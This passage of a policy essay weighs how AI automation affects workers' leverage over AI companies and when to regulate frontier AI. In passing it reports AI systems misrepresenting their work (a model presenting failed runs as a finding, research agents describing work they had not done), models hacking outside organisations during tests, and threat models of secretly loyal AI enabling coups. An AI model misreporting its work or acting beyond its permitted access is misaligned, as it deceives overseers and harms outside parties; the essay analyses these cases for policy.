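Norway is probably a more useful example for a legislature than the autocracies, because it suggests that good institutions can keep working after a government stops depending on its citizens' labour, provided they exist before the money arrives. Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Drago and Laine could reply that workers' taxes pay for the pensions, so those governments still need workers.

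In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Markets, governments and culture respond to people partly because they depend on human work, spending and attention. It may be sensible for a firm to replace a clerk with software, or for an agency to automate a decision, but each replacement removes someone who could have objected or quit. Companies that need fewer people can then spend their profits on loosening the rules, which leads to more replacement. A law could become ineffective this way without anyone repealing it.

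Other people might take power on purpose. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. The report identifies three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check:

- a leader replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader;
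- someone builds AI systems with a secret loyalty, which later systems inherit because the earlier ones help design them;
- a few people keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

After such a coup, strikes might achieve nothing because AI could do the strikers' work. Forethought acknowledges that all this requires AI far beyond what existed in 2025. But a milder version could affect ordinary regulation much sooner. If a company replaced its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, nobody on the engineering team could refuse an order that was legal but reckless, or warn an official about it.

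### How much work AI can do alone

Epoch AI tested the second premise on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it expects of employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every output.

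The mistakes were sometimes basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had to drop the task of making simple charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that job.

In a second round in November, six models, some of them new, again failed to meet the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above the best score in October, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Even if the two rounds aren't perfectly comparable, that is a lot of progress in under a month. Epoch was still hiring in October for research, design, product and media jobs, which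 include the kinds of work it had just tried to automate.

Epoch is a small research group, so other tests help show how far this applies elsewhere. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain came from better software around the models.

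GDPx, a test of AI models from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven specialist fields, including chip design, finance and law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). When the test came out in early November, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In one finance task, a model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files on a company takeover. The scores somewhat understate what the models can do, because safety filters blocked some of the work on security and biology.

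Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and that about 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because the systems described work they hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, also judged the papers. Human scientists agreed with its quality judgments only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact count is doubtful.

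AI is further behind at physical work. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had nine models steer a simulated humanoid robot. The models put no laundry into the washing machine and five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Their performance could improve faster than these scores suggest. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software with the same model raised the success rate at standing bottles upright from five in ten to ten in ten.

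These results support the second premise for now. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition leaves out most jobs, since people do much of their work away from a computer.

The effect on employment is harder to measure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, first reported in August 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly. This fits a prediction in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off people higher up. But the evidence is more than a year old and covers a small part of the workforce, so it doesn't show that employers in general need fewer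 people.

### How much AI companies need their researchers

An AI company could stop needing its own researchers long before the rest of the economy stops needing workers. The best public evidence on this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

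METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

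So far AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Staff who used the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR gives those answers little weight because they came from informal polls.

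The two numbers are compatible. If AI speeds up part of a job by a factor of *k*, and that part used to take a share *s* of the time, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If about 55% of a job goes 12 times as fast (*s* ≈ 55%, *k* = 12), the whole job goes twice as fast, because the other 45% takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has discussed the same limit for programming. If a team spends half its time on other work that it can't skip, even instant coding can at most double its output.

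This is why figures on AI-written code are weak evidence about leverage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of new code at Google is AI-generated. Dario Amodei has said that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all of their coding to AI. Those engineers could still be indispensable if they choose what to build and notice when the result is wrong.

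Chan and colleagues propose 14 better measures, though they haven't collected the data. A legislature that wants to know how much companies still need their staff could start with these:

| Measure | What would suggest that people matter less |
|---|---|
| Number and seniority of researchers | Fewer researchers while progress continues |
| Computing as a share of all research spending | A rising share |
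| How the company divides its computing between activities | More of it running AI for internal work |
| Use of AI in major decisions | AI chooses research plans or decides on releases |
| Actions AI may take without approval | A longer and more serious list |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that companies confidentially report to governments several measures of how much they depend on their staff. Headcount alone could mislead, because a growing company can hire more people while depending less on each of them. The paper also points out that there is no obvious threshold at which officials should act.

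Each company now largely judges its own progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In November, Anthropic decided that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's threshold for speeding up research. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster. That is a decent reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator that can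 keep secrets.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Customers, investors and taxpayers

A company that automated its research would still need money. Anthropic's computing commitments are about four times its annualized revenue at the end of July, and it can't meet them unless customers keep paying or investors keep lending. For now, automation probably increases its dependence on customers and investors, because the company spends more on chips per researcher.

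Customers could use this leverage, but they would have to act together. One business that cancels its subscription to protest against weak safety rules has almost no effect and loses a useful tool. A government is a better-organised customer and can make following a safety rule a condition of its contracts. Investors also have leverage, though they may want the company to develop AI faster.

Drago and Laine think that in the long run companies might sell mostly to each other and to a few rich owners, with little need for ordinary consumers. This is possible in principle, since a mining company can sell metal to a robot maker that sells robots to the mine. But those sales have value only if somebody eventually wants something the companies make, and Drago and Laine worry that very few people's wants could count.

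The government's dependence on workers is easier to track. In recent years, more than four-fifths of American federal revenue has come from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. In 2022, corporate taxes averaged 11.5% of revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes tracking how closely a country's mix of revenue comes to resemble an oil state's. A government that got 30% of its revenue from a few AI companies would have a strong reason not to suspend their best models. It would still get 70% from elsewhere, so it would not lose its independence all at once.

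### A toy model of a walkout

How fast leverage shrinks depends on whether the company can use AI's work without the work people do. The numbers in the following hypothetical model only illustrate the logic.

Suppose a company's work is worth *V*, AI can do a share *a* of it alone, and people do the rest. If the tasks are separable, meaning that each is worth something by itself, a walkout costs the company

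(1 − a)V

If AI does 90% of the work, a walkout costs the company 10% of its value. But if the company can sell nothing until all its tasks are done, a walkout costs its full value, *V*, until AI can do them all (*a* = 1), and nothing after that.

Most work is somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each product takes *m* steps, and AI can do any given step alone with probability *a*, independently of the others. Then AI can finish the product alone with probability *a* to the power *m*, and a walkout costs

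(1 − a^m)V

If each product takes one step, this is the separable case. As the number of steps per product grows, it approaches the case where every task is essential.

| Share AI can do alone | Loss with 1 step | Loss with 10 steps | Loss with 100 steps | Loss if every task is essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
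| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ten steps, staff lose almost no leverage while AI learns the first half of the work. They lose most of it as the share of the work AI has learned rises from 90% to 99%.

Suppose staff threaten a 12-week walkout unless the company delays a dangerous model by six weeks, which would lose it six weeks of output. The company should give in if it would lose at least as much output from the walkout, which happens when *a* to the power *m* is no more than one half. If tasks are separable, staff have enough leverage until AI can do 50% of the work. With ten steps they have enough until AI can do 93%, and with a hundred steps until 99.3%.

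The low scores on whole projects suggest that much real work has many essential steps. A model can meet 82% of the requirements and still fail every task, as happened at Epoch. If AI research is like this, the third premise is true but misleading. Automation may barely reduce researchers' leverage for years, then remove nearly all of it within months, and officials who watched the early stages would see little reason to hurry.

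Several things could make the decline more gradual. A company can redesign its products to leave out the steps AI does badly, or train replacements before a dispute. It can also keep a small group of loyal employees for the essential work, who would have enormous leverage while their former colleagues had none. The model also assumes that *V* is fixed. If *V* grew tenfold while AI's share of separable work rose from 50% to 90%, a walkout would cost twice as many dollars, though a smaller fraction of the company's value.

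Nobody knows when researchers would lose their leverage over the companies. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight extrapolation ignores the possibility that the last steps are the hardest. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the study and isn't confident in that finding. Still, Todd's dates fall in the first year of the new Congress. If the SAFE AI Act draft passed in January 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in July 2028, and researchers could have lost most of their leverage by then.

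### Would staff use their leverage for regulation?

The argument works only if the people with leverage also want the law. At OpenAI, staff used their power to reverse a decision by the directors most concerned about safety. Employees of AI companies often own shares, so a rule that delays a product can cost them a lot of money. But some of the employees who signed the July statement on pacing AI research would presumably support a law, though signing a statement is much easier than giving up a job.

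Enforcement is a stronger reason to think staff matter, because a single employee can be enough to expose a violation. California has no routine inspections, so it depends heavily on the whistleblowers SB 53 protects. If AI did most of a company's safety testing, fewer people would see bad results and be able to report them, so the same law would be harder to enforce.

Legislators can prepare for AI companies that employ very few researchers. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A law could require companies to keep those logs where staff and executives can't alter them, and let inspectors search them. It could also require a named person to approve major training runs and releases, so that somebody has to know about each decision and answer for it. But approval is no safeguard if that person signs hundreds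 of decisions a day without understanding them.

### Power that doesn't come from labour

In June, the Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline with a letter. Anthropic complied because it was an American company under the government's authority, and no worker had to withhold anything. The same letter would probably have worked on a fully automated Anthropic, as long as its computers and owners were in the United States. This is a serious problem for the argument that companies' need for people makes regulation easier now, because most regulation depends on the same kind of government authority. A company with no employees still needs a legal right to its property and courts that enforce its contracts.

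AI companies also need chips, electricity and land. *The Intelligence Curse* itself predicts that these will keep their value, since AI can't run without them. They are hard to hide, because a large data centre needs a building, a grid connection and a steady supply of chips that only a few companies can make. Legislatures can attach conditions to all of these. Automated research might make companies easier to control in this way, because they would spend more of their money on equipment that officials can find.

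People also have some leverage through physical work. If robots can't do simple physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, AI companies will need electricians and builders for a while after they stop needing many of their programmers. A union of construction workers might then be able to slow AI development when a union of researchers couldn't.

But control over equipment doesn't necessarily give the public any control. The chip suppliers hold shares in the AI companies, so they have little reason to cut off their customers for the public's sake. A president who can cut off a data centre's electricity might demand help with surveillance rather than better safety. If AI replaced the soldiers and civil servants who can now refuse an illegal order, control over chips and electricity would be just as effective, but fewer people would share it. To limit this danger, Forethought recommends that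 governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Government can also become dependent on the companies. An agency that has replaced its analysts with a model can't easily switch that model off, even if the law allows it. This dependence would weaken a regulator however much legal authority it had. The regulator could limit the problem by keeping enough trained staff to work without the model, or by making sure it could move quickly to a competitor's model.

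The argument about labour claims only that regulation will be harder later, not that it is easy now. Some critics would say it's already too late, because the companies are so powerful that their need for workers makes little difference. They could point out that no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI has passed, which is a good reason to doubt that regulation is easy now. Even if automation stopped tomorrow, regulation could still get harder because of the companies' wealth and lobbying, irreversible technical changes, and the years it takes to build an agency, so someone could expect it to get harder without accepting the claim about labour.

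### Job losses as political pressure

Automation could instead make regulation easier by giving more people a reason to demand it. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue in *Automation and its Discontents* that rapid job losses could create enough anger for an international ban on research into the most advanced AI. Companies would find it harder to explain away millions of unemployed people than an accident, which they can dismiss as a technical fault that they have fixed. Unions would have an obvious reason to join a campaign for a ban, as would small businesses facing ruin. Labour movements also have more members than AI safety groups, and some experience of working across borders.

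In their account, how quickly people lose their jobs matters a great deal. If many people lose their jobs suddenly and together, they can see a common cause. If the losses are slow, some workers move to new kinds of work, governments buy off the rest with small concessions, and many blame themselves for not having learned the right skills. The decline in hiring of young people looks more like the slow case, since someone who never got a first job has no colleagues to organise with.

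Sterri and Skjelbred conclude from this that people who want a ban might have to let automation happen quickly, and perhaps oppose measures that soften its effects, such as income support. They admit that this is ethically dubious. It could also backfire, because mass unemployment might lead voters to support an authoritarian government, or leave more people both skilled and angry enough to misuse AI. Campaigners who had encouraged the job losses would also have trouble leading the people who lost their jobs.

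One objection is that the most dangerous models may arrive before the job losses. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that widespread automation should come first, because investors won't pay for ever more capable AI unless companies earn money from it along the way. The evidence from 2026 doesn't support this very well. Companies have earned a lot of money from models that cannot yet replace most workers. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to Mowshowitz.

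The toy model can show how pressure and leverage might combine. Suppose the demand for regulation rises in proportion to *a*, the share of work AI can do, and that the political force behind a law is this demand multiplied by the leverage of the people who want it. With separable tasks, the force is

a(1 − a)

which is greatest when AI can do half of all work. With ten steps per product, it is *a*(1 − *a*^10), which peaks at about 79% and then falls quickly. On these assumptions, the best time to pass a law is neither the earliest nor the latest. Nobody could steer by this in practice, since the peak would be visible only after it had passed.

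Unlike strikers, voters don't lose their power when they lose their jobs. If elections are fair and the government obeys the legislature, job losses would make it easier to pass a law later by increasing demand for one, though a company with fewer employees who could act as witnesses would still be harder to police. Voters also don't seem to need mass unemployment to want action, since most already preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI before the November midterms.

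## Acting early against waiting to learn more

A legislature that regulates frontier models in 2027 has to guess what its rules will apply to. If it waits until 2032, it will know much more but may not be able to change much. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

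### Collingridge's dilemma and his way out

Collingridge's example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but so much had come to depend on cars that change was slow and expensive.

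Collingridge thought that technology could be controlled even though trying to predict its effects was hopeless. He advised favoring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that people who cite the dilemma often neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and keeping any one of them from becoming too entrenched. In a statute, the equivalents would be expiry dates, thresholds that a regulator can change, and orders that lapse unless renewed.

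Croy objects that flexibility costs money too. In 1908 nobody could have said what monitoring air pollution would cost or whether it was worth doing. If prediction is impossible, a government can't know how much flexibility to buy. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. An electric car was new in 1990, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars.

The same is true of AI. People already know what happens when someone hacks a hospital, even though nobody knows what models will be able to do in 2032. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, and that regulators mostly cope when they do. Regulators struggle when a technology causes harm in a new way, or when one name covers a loose collection of technologies. The review gives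 AI as an example of such a collection. If this is right, it is easier to write a good early law about models that break into computers than one about AI in general.

### Is law simply too slow?

Another common claim is that technology moves faster than law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the "pacing problem" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). Larry Downes put it more strongly in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018) discusses the pacing problem together with the Collingridge dilemma.

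The pacing problem is separate from the problem of not knowing what to regulate, though. A legislature that could pass a law in a day still wouldn't know what to put in it. The two problems also make each other worse, because while Congress spends two years studying a model, companies replace it several times.

One popular fix is to write laws that don't mention any particular technology. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that such laws work for existing technologies but not for ones that keep changing, so a legal system also needs institutions that can keep adapting the rules. That is a reason to create a regulator early, even if most of its rules come later.

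### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

The early internet shows the risk of waiting. Researchers began warning about weak computer security in the 1970s, when the network was still a government project. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and reached 5–10% of them within a day. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the government missed its chance to build security into the design, and that Americans still suffer fraud and data theft as a result.

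In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) makes a similar argument about AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. The paper examines what could prevent governments from stopping AI if they later decided they had to, and doesn't assume that they should stop it now.

Barnett assumes that they would do it through an international agreement. Countries would ban training above a compute limit, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Barnett lists fifteen ways they could lose this option, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

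| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Somebody finds a way to fool the monitoring |
| Compute limits | Better algorithms; new methods, including letting models think for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure to restrict research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
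| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; countries' refusal to allow inspections; weak enforcement |

The hardware group is about finding the chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is now in a fairly small number of large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the chips more widely.

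Compute limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about seven months to two years.

The dangerous-models group gets the worst ratings because models are easy to copy. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted.

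Barnett rates company influence as reversible, which weakens the popular argument that legislatures must act fast because AI companies will soon be too powerful to regulate. A later legislature can overrule a lobby that won for years, as Congress did with the electricity holding companies in 1935. But company influence can still do permanent damage if it lasts long enough. If lobbying delayed chip tracking by three years, voters could replace the legislators responsible, but officials would still have to find the chips that went untracked. Barnett also thinks company influence worsens society's dependence on AI, which is harder to undo.

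The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett attaches no probabilities to the fifteen pathways. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and concludes from this that governments should act early. That argument is reasonable for measures with small downsides, but it would justify almost any measure at almost any time if governments ignored the downsides.

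Barnett recommends fairly modest steps: tracking AI chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, making developers report capabilities and incidents, and starting talks with China. The paper gives much less guidance on when to pass liability or disclosure laws, which don't need comprehensive monitoring of training runs.

### Build the regulator now, write the strict rules later

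Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a way to get most of the benefit of acting early without guessing what the rules should be. Governments would avoid strict rules for now, but spend heavily on being able to write and enforce them. The argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm it will cause, or how best to govern it.
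3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Someone could accept the first three and still want to wait, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and design flexible legal powers. They would start with reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, better security at the companies and higher pay for government experts. The burden on companies would be small. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

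The government's behaviour in June is decent evidence for the fourth assumption. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials were unprepared for the Fable 5 dispute and had to improvise. An agency with its own testers might have found out within days whether the jailbreak was serious.

A common objection is that regulators who are given new powers will use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this concern. But the June episode suggests that an unprepared government may still intervene, using cruder methods. Bullock (2026) adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies might prefer a government that can regulate competently.

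A bigger weakness is timing. If Congress starts building an agency in January 2027 and the work takes three years, the agency won't be ready until January 2030, which could be too late if companies automate most AI research in 2027 or 2028. The plan also relies on Congress passing strict rules once the danger is clear, and Barnett argues that people may not notice when it becomes too late. Winter and Bullock partly address this with "if-then" rules, which Congress passes in advance but which take effect only if a specified event happens, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability.

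### The case for waiting

Rules that legislators write before they know enough can outlast the problem they were meant to solve. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which is still in force. Congress had digital tape in mind, so it required digital music recorders to block copies of copies and required makers of recorders and blank media to pay royalties. The act's definition of a recorder left out ordinary computers, which people soon used to copy music. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the act didn't cover an early portable MP3 player either.

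That law probably did little damage, because it soon applied to hardly anyone. An obsolete rule is worse if it still binds people or lets through what it was meant to stop. Winter and Bullock think California's SB 1047 would have had the second problem, because within months DeepSeek trained a model for far less than the bill's $100 million threshold, at least counting only the final training run. A regulator could have updated the threshold more quickly than a legislature.

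Winter and Bullock also think that leaving the internet alone worked out better than regulating home taping. This seems to contradict Bommasani and colleagues, but both could be right. Leaving online business alone helped it grow, but it was a mistake not to have an early, narrow rule on network security, a problem that engineers already understood.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues for waiting much longer. Dickinson argues that legislatures have overreacted to new technologies since the printing press, and that general laws on fraud, injury and contracts already deal with most of the harm. Early rules are based on guesses, and the biggest companies have the most influence over those guesses. Changing the rules is then so laborious that agencies leave them alone or govern through informal guidance.

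This is a good argument against a special statute for each new kind of AI fraud. It is weaker for agents that act on their own, because the main American hacking statute requires intent. Courts could develop negligence law to cover such cases, but only after harm has occurred and one lawsuit at a time.

#### Will slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and computers did. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes their view as a prediction that institutions and regulation will set the pace of adoption, with no sudden jump. If they are right, legislators can see how early uses go wrong and correct the rules before most people depend on the technology.

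*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual reasons to expect slow adoption of AI: organisations need regulatory approval, worry about liability, have to reorganise their work and lack the infrastructure. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and more capable systems might solve some of these problems themselves.

AI adoption has been uneven so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years, while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. The report warns that policies may come too early if they assume fast adoption, and may not be enough if they assume slow adoption.

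Slow adoption gives legislators time to deal with harms that come from widespread use, such as job losses or bad medical advice. It doesn't help with harms that need no adoption. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, for example, involved no customers, and a criminal with a stolen model could do damage before hospitals have reorganised to use AI.

In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government, both of which are also on Winter and Bullock's list. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly disagree with people who want to restrict who can build or have powerful models.

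#### Waiting for compliance to get cheaper

AI may also reduce the work needed to comply with the law, so a requirement that would be wasteful now could be worth imposing later. For example, a safety report that takes ten people a month to prepare today might take one person using an AI model a few days in 2030.

But this is only a reason to delay duties that are expensive now, and Congress could pass those duties today and have them take effect once compliance costs less than a stated amount. Someone would have to measure that cost, and companies would have an incentive to exaggerate it. The saving also matters much less for the largest developers, who can already afford to pay ten people for a month.

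### A rule for deciding what to do now

A simple calculation can help show which of these disagreements matter. A government should prepare a power now if

K < p × q × H

where K is the cost of preparing, p is the chance that the government will need the power, q is the chance that it would otherwise have lost the power by then, and H is the harm that the power would avoid.

Suppose the preparation is a testing agency funded at $100 million a year, the amount in the June draft of the Great American AI Act. Five years would cost $500 million. Suppose also that the danger is a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, and that a prepared government would prevent it half the time. H is then $500 billion. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates.

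| Case | p | q | H | p × q × H | Worth $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | $500 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Danger is unlikely | 1% | 20% | $500 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Slow adoption leaves time | 10% | 2% | $500 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| Danger is unlikely and there is time | 1% | 2% | $500 billion | $100 million | No |
| Harm is much smaller | 10% | 20% | $20 billion | $400 million | No |
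| Danger is likely and the window is closing | 50% | 50% | $5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | Yes |

With H at $500 billion, the agency is worth its cost whenever p × q is above 0.1%. A 2% chance of needing the power and a 10% chance of losing it give 0.2%, so the agency would still be worth its cost. A government doesn't need accurate probabilities if nearly every plausible pair leads to the same decision, which also partly answers Croy.

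Winter and Bullock go much further and want governments to spend almost without limit. They argue that even if a measure is 95% likely to be wasted, the remaining 5% would justify the cost "a thousand times over". At the starting point in the table, a 5% chance of working reduces the expected benefit from $10 billion to $500 million, so the agency only breaks even. To justify its cost a thousand times over, H would have to be $500 trillion, or about four times the world's annual economic output. That isn't absurd if the harm is human extinction, or if they count enormous benefits from AI that goes well. But their conclusion then depends on those assumptions, and people who reject them can still support a good testing agency.

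The value of q also varies a lot between measures. It is high for tracking chips, because chips are hard to find again after someone resells them. It is low for raising a fine, since Congress can do that in any year it has the votes. A legislature with limited time should therefore probably deal with chip tracking before it debates fines.

#### Strict rules have to clear a higher bar

A strict rule can also do harm if legislators design it badly. It is worth adopting now only if

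K + d × B < p × q × H

where d is the chance of a bad design and B is what the bad design costs before someone fixes it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a licensing rule is badly designed, and that a bad one blocks $10 billion worth of useful AI each year. If Congress takes four years to fix it, B is $40 billion and the expected cost of bad design is $20 billion. Adding the same $500 million for the agency makes $20.5 billion.

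| Case | Total expected cost | p × q × H | Adopt now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, four years to fix | $20.5 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Same, but the rule expires after one year | $5.5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| Four years to fix, but q is 60% | $20.5 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
| Rule expires after one year, but p is 2% | $5.5 billion | $2 billion | No |

In this example, the expiry date is worth $15 billion, which is a fairly strong argument for Collingridge's advice to favor decisions that are easy to correct. But companies can try to wait out a temporary rule or lobby against renewing it.

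The formula leaves out the expected harm from a government misusing its new power, which belongs on the left-hand side. Omitting it makes acting look better than it is. The formula also leaves out the harm that a strict rule might prevent during the years otherwise spent waiting, which belongs on the right-hand side, and this omission makes acting look worse than it is.

### Did regulation get harder in 2026?

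In late 2026, it became easier to find sponsors in Congress for ambitious bills on frontier AI, even though models were more capable and their developers richer than ever before. This suggests that regulation is not always easier earlier.

In mid-2025 the main proposal before Congress was to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but nothing replaced it. The Trump administration then spent months dismissing security concerns and trying to override state laws. After Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026, according to Bullock, officials who had dismissed the risks started to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered licensing AI models the way the government licenses drugs. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a federal AI bill. Lori Trahan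 finally agreed, and wrote that Mythos was the reason.

Then came the attack on Hugging Face. Lau and colleagues give the sequence:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face reports a break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says that its models did it, and that it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill to create a framework for testing models before deployment.
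- **23 July:** Representatives introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act appears on the same day.
- **30 July:** Anthropic says that its models hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left them connected to the internet.
- **31 July:** Watchdog groups ask Congress to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

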